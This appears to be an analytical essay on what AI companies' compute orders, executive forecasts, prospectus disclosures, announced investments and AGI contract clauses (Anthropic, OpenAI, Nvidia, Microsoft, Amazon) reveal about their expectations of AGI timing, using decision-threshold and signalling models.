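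Waiting is also less valuable if the company can resell the centre. If it could get $90 billion for the centre when demand was weak, it should order now if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 40 per cent. Chips have been easy to resell during the recent shortage, but if demand for AI were weak, many companies would be trying to sell at once, so recent resale prices are a poor guide to what the company would get.

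Waiting to invest is worthwhile only for managers who are unsure about demand and expect to learn more soon. A company that holds back for this reason shows that its managers are unsure about the next year or two, but they may still think there is a high chance of AGI in either year.

### Cheap bets by sceptics

The same arithmetic can lead a sceptic to invest. Suppose a cloud company can pay $10 million to keep its place in the queue for a grid connection, and the place would bring a net gain of $290 million if demand for AI soared. The threshold probability is 10/(10 + 290), or about 3 per cent, so the company should pay even if its managers are 95 per cent sure they will never use the connection. Economists call this a growth option, a small payment now that preserves the chance to make a larger investment later. Early stakes in start-ups and deposits on land often work in the same way.

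Venture investors create such options by paying in stages. Imagine a laboratory that needs $1 billion to test an idea and another $19 billion to build the full system, which would be worth $200 billion if it worked. Investors who had to commit all $20 billion at the start would need at least a 10 per cent chance of success. Suppose instead that they can stop after the test, and that a good result would raise the chance of success to 40 per cent. Continuing after a good result would then be worth 0.4 × 200 − 19, or $61 billion. A chance of about 1.6 per cent of getting that result is enough to justify the first billion, even though the overall chance of success is then less than 0.7 per cent.

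The second payment reveals more about investors' beliefs than the first, because it makes sense only if they then see at least a 9.5 per cent chance of success. But it reflects their beliefs after seeing the test, not when they first backed the laboratory. The example also assumes that the first investors can continue on the original terms. If others can bid up the price after a good test, the early stake is worth less, so the first investors need to be more optimistic to buy it.

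Technology executives have used a similar argument to defend spending much larger sums. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for the equipment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that the risk of moving too slowly was higher.

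If missing out would cost a company k times as much as overbuilding, investing is worthwhile when the probability of AI succeeding exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is below 50 per cent whenever underinvesting is the greater risk, and it falls to 10 per cent if missing out would cost nine times as much. An executive who sincerely cites the greater risk of underinvesting is therefore saying that the company would spend the money even if AI's success were fairly unlikely. However, the argument justifies some investment better than it justifies the last $50 billion, since the first few data centres probably provide most of the protection against being left behind.

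If Anthropic owed $1 trillion for computing in a year and earned $800 billion, it would lose about as much as Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion dollars. Meta could survive that loss but Anthropic, in February, could not, so Amodei and Zuckerberg could have made opposite decisions even with identical timelines.

### What Anthropic has since earned and bought

The growth that Amodei wouldn't bet on continued. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue equivalent to $68 billion a year, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion at the start of 2026 would have produced a figure of about $42 billion by the middle of the quarter.

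We can't yet tell whether the trillion-dollar order would have ruined the company. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, after growing 144 per cent in the second. At 47 per cent a quarter, it would multiply by 4.6 in a year and reach about $560 billion a year by the end of 2027, far too little to pay for the order. If growth instead returned to tenfold a year from the start of 2027, revenue would reach $1.2 trillion a year by then, enough to cover it.

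Having too little computing capacity has cost Anthropic money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter. Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than its long-term contracts and blames it for most of the swing from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Non-cash charges of $2 billion for employees' charitable donations also contributed. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage or capacity limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Gemini.

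These shortages fit Amodei's account, in which he knowingly accepted a risk of turning customers away. But they don't test the decision he described to Patel, because with a lead time of one to two years, Anthropic must have ordered much of its 2026 capacity in 2024 or 2025. The shortages do give an idea of the size of H, the cost of ordering late. If short-term computing costs 50% more than long-term computing (an invented figure), the premium came to about $1.7 billion in the quarter, or a tenth of revenue. The customers who left would add to that, but the total loss would still be far smaller than bankruptcy.

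Anthropic has also signed much larger contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), it owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, that averages about $117 billion a year through 2030, far below $1 trillion. In February, Patel guessed that Anthropic would have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, and Amodei said his numbers were too small. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, puts the planned capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, so Amodei was right, though not by a huge margin.

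Many of the contracts leave room to change course. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, find $213.8 billion that depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that a party can terminate. However, Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it.

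Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are more flexible still. They are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But according to Cape Fear Advisors, either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027, which would end both deals by the end of May. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX at most $22 billion from November to the end of May. The other $100 billion or so is closer to an option than a purchase, as one would expect from a buyer who values waiting. SpaceX can also cancel, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it most.

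The $900.9 billion total probably reflects revenue growth more than a change in expected timelines since February. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is about what Anthropic now earns in a year, whereas the order Amodei turned down was 100 times its revenue at the time. A chief executive who thought AGI was decades away might have signed similar contracts after seeing sales grow twelvefold.

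Fear of ruin explains less of Anthropic's caution than it did in February. The company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay two years of bills at the coming year's rate with no revenue, and its share offering has since added to that. According to 界面's *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026), Amodei said on 19 November that the company's spending commitments looked less enormous beside its cash and revenue, and that it still tried not to overestimate its computing needs. If Anthropic orders computing cautiously for 2029 despite having this much money and willing suppliers, its caution will be better evidence of doubt about early revenue than Amodei's refusal was.

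### Upper and lower bounds

How much an investor's choice reveals depends on how high the threshold is.

| Bet | Investor accepts | Investor declines |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 for a net gain of 29 | Above 3%, which shows almost nothing | Below 3%, a tight upper bound |
| Gain 1 if on time, lose 4 if late | Above 80%, a tight lower bound | Below 80%, which shows little |

Turning down a cheap bet on AGI is the best evidence that someone doubts it will come soon. If a cloud company with plenty of cash refused to pay even a small deposit for power that it could use in 2030, its managers would have to think a surge in demand very unlikely. This inference holds only if the company could have had the power and could not expect to get it as cheaply a year later. We can infer little about timelines when someone refuses an expensive bet, as Amodei did, or takes a cheap one, as the first investors in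 a laboratory often do.

A large, binding purchase gives a lower bound on the buyer's confidence that AI will arrive soon if the purchase would lose money should AI arrive late. This excludes contracts the buyer can cancel and equipment that would pay for itself through ordinary cloud computing. Anthropic's firm commitments to the three cloud companies imply some confidence in its future sales, but sales at today's level might be enough to pay for them. If Anthropic signed a binding contract to buy $1 trillion of computing for 2029 while its revenue was still a small fraction of that, its managers would almost certainly expect enormous revenue by 2029.

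## How far do stated forecasts and announced sums serve as signals?

Anthropic's computing orders in early 2026 were consistent with a wide range of timelines, and Patel learned Amodei's own view only by asking him. Executives constantly state such views in interviews, company goals and share prospectuses, and companies announce investments they haven't yet made. The people making these statements usually gain something if others believe them, whether or not they believe the statements themselves. The statements can therefore mislead, even though their dates and amounts often make them look easier to interpret than a purchase.

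### Signals that cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains why employers might pay more for workers with degrees even if studying taught nothing useful. Studying is harder for less able people, so if the extra pay is enough to persuade able people to get a degree but not the rest, a degree shows ability. A costly signal is informative because people who lack the hidden quality wouldn't find it worth sending.

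A binding purchase can reveal a belief in the same way. Let B be what a buyer gains from looking confident about AI, such as cheaper capital or better recruits, whether or not AI arrives on time. With G and L again standing for the gain and the loss, the threshold rule becomes

p > (L − B) / (G + L).

Suppose an order for computing power earns a laboratory $2 billion if powerful AI arrives on time and loses it $10 billion otherwise. If looking confident is worth nothing, the laboratory should order only if it puts the chance above 83 per cent. If looking confident is worth $4 billion, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and at $8 billion it is 17 per cent. Above $10 billion, every laboratory should place the order whatever it believes, so the order is no evidence of the timeline it expects. During a boom, when confident companies can raise large sums, even an expensive purchase may be a weak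 signal.

### Talk that costs nothing

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Cheap talk consists of statements that the speaker can make without direct penalty and the listener can't check. It is informative only as far as the speaker and listener want the same thing.

Their model applies to timelines. Suppose an executive knows when AGI will arrive, while a listener considers every date between 2027 and 2047 equally likely. The listener wants to act on the true date, but the executive wants the listener to act as if it were two years earlier. If the listener believed exact dates, the executive would subtract two years. A listener who expected this would add the two years back, and the executive would then subtract four, so exact dates can't be credible.

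In the model, the executive can still choose credibly between two vague statements, "soon" for the first 14 years and "later" for the last six. An executive who expects AGI in 2041 would like the listener to act on 2039. That is five years from the average date for both "soon" (2034) and "later" (2044), so this executive has no reason to prefer either. Executives who expect an earlier date prefer to say "soon". If the executive wanted to shift the date by only six months, four statements could be credible. If the desired shift were five years or more, no statement would convey any information.

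The model leaves out reputation. Someone who will need people to believe them again has a reason to be accurate, though that reason is weaker for a forecast about 2040 than for one about next year.

### Five audiences

When executives speak to investors, their main incentive is to give an early date for AGI. To investors who require a return of 15 per cent a year, the same success is worth about 2.7 times as much if it is three years away instead of ten. But investors punish companies that miss financial targets, so an executive who promises AGI early may still have good reason to promise profits late. Augment Pulse describes reports that Anthropic told investors in summer 2025 not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. The company made an operating profit as early as the second quarter of 2026, although a loss followed.

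Recruiting also gives executives a reason to state early dates. A researcher who expects AGI within three years may want to join a leading laboratory now and will see its shares as more valuable. An early date may deter some people who worry about AI's dangers, but the laboratory can try to reassure them by talking about safety without changing the date.

Concern about customers could lead a company selling AI services to forecast an earlier or a later date. The company wants businesses to fear being left behind, which favours an early date. But a customer who expects a far better system next year may refuse to sign a three-year contract for the current one, which favours a later date.

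Rivals that think a competitor is close to AGI might give up or spend more to catch up. A laboratory that has made a secret discovery has a strong reason to say nothing, or to sound less optimistic than it is. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up other developers.

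A company has reason to state an early date for AGI because governments may offer faster permits or more electricity if they believe it is close, and because a large laboratory might welcome safety rules that smaller ones can't afford. A company that fears strict regulation or public alarm would prefer to state a later date. Its lawyers would too, since a company that has publicly predicted a danger will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down danger in its original prospectus to sound like a normal company, while presenting "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as its core business plan. A company can therefore emphasise speed and understate danger to the same audience.

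Because these motives conflict, an observer can't correct executives' forecasts by adding a fixed number of years. Comparing what the same person tells different audiences would be more informative, since a genuine belief shouldn't change with the listener.

### What a wrong statement costs

| Statement | What the speaker can lose | Who decides whether it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given on a podcast | Some credibility | Usually nobody |
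| Dated company goal | Credibility with staff and investors | Often the company itself |
| Letter of intent | Credibility, and perhaps a partner | The public |
| Statement in a share prospectus | Damages, if it was false or misleading | A court |
| Binding contract | The agreed payments | The other party, or a court |

Amodei would lose little credibility if genius-level AI didn't arrive within one to three years, a forecast he put at "50/50". Suppose a listener initially thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent. If the AI doesn't arrive in that time, the listener's confidence in the 50 per cent figure falls only from 50 to 36 per cent.

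Firmer predictions can also be hard to judge. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but he did not specify whose code he meant. That October he maintained that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with, although it clearly hadn't across the software industry.

Company goals are usually more specific. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second. This is some evidence that the schedule was serious, but OpenAI was judging its own success, and there is no standard test for an automated research intern.

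A goal can also be more optimistic than a forecast. Managers may choose a date they think they have only a 30 per cent chance of meeting, because a demanding deadline makes people work faster. The March 2028 goal suggests that OpenAI's leaders think an automated researcher is possible by then, but they may still expect it to take longer. Spending commitments that OpenAI could meet only with such a researcher would show much more confidence.

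### Anthropic's prospectus

Companies choose their words more carefully when selling shares. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, it gave neither a price nor the number of shares. The prospectus it published in October revealed much more, especially about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing dangerous AI, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI to contribute substantially to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings the progress that would otherwise have taken two. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers found the earlier wording unclear.

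Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the prospectus.

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based the last conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. This is consistent with its statement a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The prospectus therefore shows that Anthropic expects AI to speed up research a great deal, but doesn't give a date for AGI.

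Under American law, a statement in a prospectus is riskier for a company than a podcast remark. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Earlier drafts matter less because they can still change. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, states on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

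Companies such as Nvidia invoke a legal "safe harbor" for the forward-looking statements in their quarterly filings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection, so Anthropic could not rely on it for forecasts made in one.

However, Anthropic wouldn't automatically be liable if the acceleration never came. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors would probably have to show that Anthropic didn't expect the doubling, or that it misled them by leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion. They would also need to have lost money. Public investors paid more than $90 billion for Anthropic's shares, at $83 each. If the price fell to $60 and a tenth of the fall was due to a false statement about research, their damages would be about $2.6 billion.

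The risk of paying damages makes it more likely that Anthropic's managers believed what they wrote. But it discourages overstatement less when the statement is also a warning, because investors are more likely to sue over a danger the company hid than over one it exaggerated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings are an inexpensive way to protect against lawsuits, and faster research attracts investors, so Anthropic had two reasons to declare early that the threshold had been met.

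Anthropic also had a reason to delay the declaration. According to Zinner, its policy calls for much closer monitoring of AI development once the threshold is reached, along with ambitious work on security and model testing. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the policy's more demanding industry-wide recommendations alone. The declaration may therefore place a burden on Anthropic, but a much smaller one than a binding promise to slow down would.

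### Nvidia's $100 billion

Announced investments can be just as hard to interpret as forecasts. On 22 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia, which outlined a deal the two companies hoped to make. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI brought at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. OpenAI expected to settle the details within weeks and described the computing as a step "on the path to deploying superintelligence".

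| Date | Nvidia's investment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent |
| 2 December 2025 | Up to $100 billion | No definitive agreement |
| 1 February 2026 | Well below $100 billion in the current round | "Never a commitment", according to Nvidia |
| 3 February 2026 | $20 billion | Reportedly close to agreement |
| 27 February 2026 | $30 billion | Announced as part of a $110 billion round |
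| 31 March 2026 | $30 billion | Round completed at $122 billion |

Roytburg (2025) reports in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed* that Nvidia's shares rose 4 per cent on news of the OpenAI deal in September. The company was then worth more than $4 trillion, so the rise added over $160 billion to its value, more than the planned investment itself. Analysts thought the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue.

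In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement and that Nvidia's sales outlook didn't include the deal. Nvidia had also stated in a securities filing that there was "no assurance" it would complete the investment, and that filing was a better guide to what followed than the press release.

At the end of January, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled. The newspaper's sources said that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had privately criticised OpenAI's lack of business discipline, according to *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026). Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense" and promised a "huge" investment, but said that Nvidia would invest one step at a time. Two days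 later, Bloomberg published *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026). On 25 February, Nvidia was still telling investors that it was "finalizing" an agreement and might not complete it, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). On 27 February, it agreed to invest $30 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026).

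Nvidia didn't pay OpenAI even the $30 billion all at once. In the three months to 26 April, it put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, so at least $11.4 billion of its OpenAI investment must have remained unpaid. It had promised another $27 billion of investments, "subject to certain contingencies", and expected to make them by January 2027. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October. That total exceeds $30 billion but includes other investments, so it doesn't prove that Nvidia had paid OpenAI in full.

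Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI fell from $100 billion to $30 billion, but Huang's reported doubts concerned OpenAI and its competitors, not the pace of AI progress, so the cut does not show that Nvidia's confidence in AI fell by 70 per cent. The original plan also spread the money over several years. Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership* describes $10 billion up front and further payments for each gigawatt completed. If OpenAI had finished one gigawatt by the end of 2026, Nvidia might have paid $10 billion or $20 billion by then. The $30 billion deal was smaller in total, but probably larger in its first year.

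Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the same round, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) reports that only $15 billion was initially secure. The other $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At most $75 billion of the $110 billion OpenAI announced was therefore unconditional.

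Guarantees can also shrink. Nvidia had planned a $250 billion backstop for OpenAI, a promise to cover certain obligations if OpenAI couldn't. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reports that the figure had fallen below $120 billion by August. Because Nvidia pays only if OpenAI can't meet those obligations, the size of the backstop doesn't mean Nvidia expects to spend that much.

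### How an announcement can change what others do

An announcement can discourage rivals before anyone has spent much. Suppose a rival is considering a data centre that would gain it $30 billion if the announced computing capacity never appears and lose it $20 billion if it does. The rival should build only if it thinks the chance that the capacity will appear is below 60 per cent. A company that raises this estimate from 50 to 70 per cent with a press release has deterred the rival from building at almost no cost.

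In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit showed that a company can deter competitors by building capacity whose cost it can't recover, because it will then want to use that capacity even if they enter. A press release or letter of intent should deter them much less. In AI, large announcements may even encourage competition, since executives who think underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting may respond by spending more.

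Announcements are probably better at attracting other funders than at signalling AI timelines. A laboratory that runs out of money halfway through an expensive project may be worth little, so each investor wants to know whether others will invest too. A fund that expects to triple its money if the laboratory raises enough, and to lose it all otherwise, should invest only if it puts the chance of full funding above one in three. News that Nvidia is investing could raise the fund's estimate above that threshold without changing anyone's AI timeline.

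OpenAI's round grew from $110 billion to $122 billion in the month after the announcement. This fits the theory, though The Decoder reports that OpenAI already expected about $10 billion from financial investors, so some of them had probably been in talks beforehand. Nvidia's credit guarantees are a more direct way to attract money, because lenders can rely on Nvidia's finances instead of the borrower's. By November these guarantees totalled $118 billion, of which $105 billion supported one data-centre project in Ohio.

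### How good are such forecasts?

Research outside AI gives some reason for caution about executives' confidence. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American finance chiefs for ranges that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36 per cent of the time. Companies whose finance chiefs gave narrower ranges also tended to invest more. Even a costly signal, such as a large investment, can therefore reflect sincere confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

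People's portfolios also reflect their stated beliefs only weakly. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues matched Vanguard clients' survey answers to their accounts. Clients who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their money in shares, far less than simple models predict. The answers were private, and the clients had nothing to gain by misleading the researchers. So a chief executive who predicts AGI soon but keeps an ordinary portfolio isn't necessarily lying.

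### Self-serving and right

A motive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative about what the speaker believes, though the statement may still be true. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an executive expects AGI within five years. If executives who expect this would say so 90 per cent of the time, and those who don't would say it 75 per cent of the time, hearing the prediction raises the observer's estimate only to 34 per cent.

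In December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's within a year, a prediction he had an obvious interest in making. He called this "maybe even the most likely world" in an interview that Fortune (2026) later described as prophetic. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue had clearly overtaken OpenAI's.

The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that Nvidia's investments had a "self-serving aspect", because its money can help customers buy its chips. But Nvidia earned $197 billion in revenue in just two of the three quarters in those nine months. Even if all $58.1 billion it spent on other companies' shares had come back as chip orders, those orders would equal less than 30 per cent of that revenue. Nvidia's investments therefore can't explain most of the demand, though its guarantees may have helped customers borrow more.

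An independent check is most useful when the speaker's motives are mixed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but, like the word "soon" in Crawford and Sobel's model, covered a wide range. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

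In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had an interest in impressing investors, yet METR, an outside evaluator, saw at least as much acceleration as the company had admitted publicly. Others can't fully check METR's finding because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, but they can now rely on the judgement of METR, which had no shares to sell, as well as Anthropic's.

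## What do business contracts that mention AGI reveal?

A contract can be better evidence than a forecast because someone with opposed interests has to agree to it. OpenAI can tell recruits that AGI is close without giving anything up. But if it asks Microsoft for a term that takes effect when AGI arrives, Microsoft will want something in return, and the sooner Microsoft expects AGI, the more it will want.

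Suppose a term would save OpenAI $60 billion at Microsoft's expense if AGI arrives before some date. If OpenAI puts the chance at 30 per cent and Microsoft at 20, the term is worth $18 billion to OpenAI and costs Microsoft $12 billion, so they can agree on a price in between. If they put the chance at 3 and 2 per cent, they can still agree, at a price between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion. An outsider who sees only the signed term can't tell which case applies. The price would show how likely the two companies think AGI is by that date, but companies usually bargain over many terms at once and rarely put a separate price on each.

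Companies also write contract terms for events they think are very unlikely. If losing a licence would cost Microsoft $50 billion, giving up $50 million to protect it is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing it is above 0.1 per cent.

### Who could declare AGI, and who would pay

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as a special case from the start. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2019 plan to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that left much open to dispute. Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it prematurely. Microsoft had by then invested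 more than $13 billion in OpenAI. An early declaration could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology, but OpenAI would have risked losing its main source of money and computing power.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had a narrower definition. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't plausibly declare AGI before then. It also tied the clause more closely to profit than to capability. A laboratory that expected human-level AI in 2027 but $100 billion of profits only by 2032 might have expected no declaration for years. However, the reported definition required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have tried to use a profit forecast to declare AGI sooner.

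By October 2025 Microsoft was in a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure as a for-profit company. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The table shows what an early declaration would have meant at each stage.

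| Agreement | What OpenAI would gain | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sole control of its AGI technology | Access to that technology |
| 2023 | The same, but only once its systems could generate about $100 billion of profit | Access to that technology, after OpenAI became able to pay early investors in full |
| October 2025 | An end to revenue-share payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods | Those payments and rights, but not its licence to models and products through 2032 |
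| April 2026 | Nothing from the revenue share, which no longer depends on AGI | No revenue-share payments |

The revenue share was 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue from 2028 to 2030 were $300 billion, a declaration verified at the end of 2027 would have saved it $60 billion under the October terms. But Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so its share of that saving would have been roughly $16 billion. The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, and a declaration would also have lifted the limit on the computing it could use for models built with OpenAI's technology. The companies' interests were therefore opposed, but less than the revenue share alone suggests.

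### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it hadn't changed (Microsoft, 2026). Two months later, they rewrote the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to an undisclosed total. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, it had been paying OpenAI 20 per cent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud.

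Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is gone. They are clearly right about the revenue share, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention research methods, so a verified declaration of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to those before 2030. The change also removed one of OpenAI's reasons to announce AGI, which should matter to Kalshi traders betting on such an announcement.

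OpenAI could have agreed to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 even if it expected AGI before then. In October, the companies had said only that the revenue share would end when AGI was verified, although the full contract may also have set an end date. If it didn't, the amendment helps Microsoft if AGI comes early and helps OpenAI if AGI comes late.

Suppose OpenAI would pay $10 billion a year until the panel verified AGI, at the end of either 2028 or 2040. Agreeing to stop at the end of 2030 instead would cost it an extra $20 billion if the date turned out to be 2028 and save it $100 billion if it was 2040. OpenAI should accept if it puts the chance of the 2028 date below 100/(100 + 20), or 83 per cent. Discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year lowers this threshold to about 75 per cent. A company could therefore have preferred the fixed date even if it thought AGI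 by 2028 was more likely than not.

### Why did they remove the clause?

Microsoft may have wanted to remove the clause because AGI seemed close enough to threaten its income. It gave up valuable exclusive rights in the same deal, which it might have done if it feared losing them anyway. OpenAI also began its announcement by citing the rapid pace of innovation. But the companies had confirmed the clause only two months before, so their expectations would have had to change quickly for the approach of AGI to be the main reason.

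Another possibility is that the companies removed the clause because AGI was too vague to enforce. They had moved from a general definition to a profit test and then to a panel, which they announced without naming its members or criteria. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, the losing side would have had strong reason to challenge a decision. However, the clause had been vague since 2019, so this doesn't explain why they waited until April 2026 to remove it.

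The companies' wish for certainty and commercial freedom explains the timing best. The Decoder cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up some revenue to reach more business customers and was likely to go public soon. Investors would find it easier to value a capped payment ending in 2030 than one that might stop whenever a panel reached a decision. OpenAI itself gave flexibility and certainty as its reasons for the changes.

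These explanations can all be partly true. If both companies had been sure that nobody could credibly declare AGI before 2030, neither would have gained anything by making payments through 2030 independent of AGI. At least one of them probably saw some chance of a declaration, or of an expensive dispute about one, though that chance could have been quite small.

Records of the negotiations would help to tell the explanations apart. If Microsoft offered several billion dollars to remove the AGI condition before Amazon became an issue, and its managers justified the offer with a high probability of AGI by 2030, short timelines would be the likely reason. If the lawyers mostly discussed how a panel could decide whether AGI had been reached, the likely reason would be that the condition was vague. If Microsoft agreed to remove the condition only as part of settling the dispute over Amazon, the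 removal would be weak evidence of either side's timeline. It would also help to know what happened to the research methods, because a company that expected AGI soon would fight hard to keep access to them afterwards, whereas one that mainly wanted predictable payments might not.

### Amazon's $35 billion

The milestone attached to $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI may have been AGI. The Information reported this possibility in February 2026, while the companies were still negotiating, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to The Standard.

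Amazon signed the deal two days later, and its regulatory filings confirm only some of the details. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The obligation would end on 31 December 2028. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract itself, calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon blacked out the definition in the public version, along with that of a "Specified Event" that could prevent the purchase. The commitment would also lapse if the companies ended their commercial collaboration, so the $35 billion depended on more than technical progress or a public offering.

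OpenAI hasn't clearly denied that the milestone was AGI. On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. But under the reported terms, Amazon would have had to pay when AGI was reached, rather than being allowed to stop, so Altman's remark doesn't address them.

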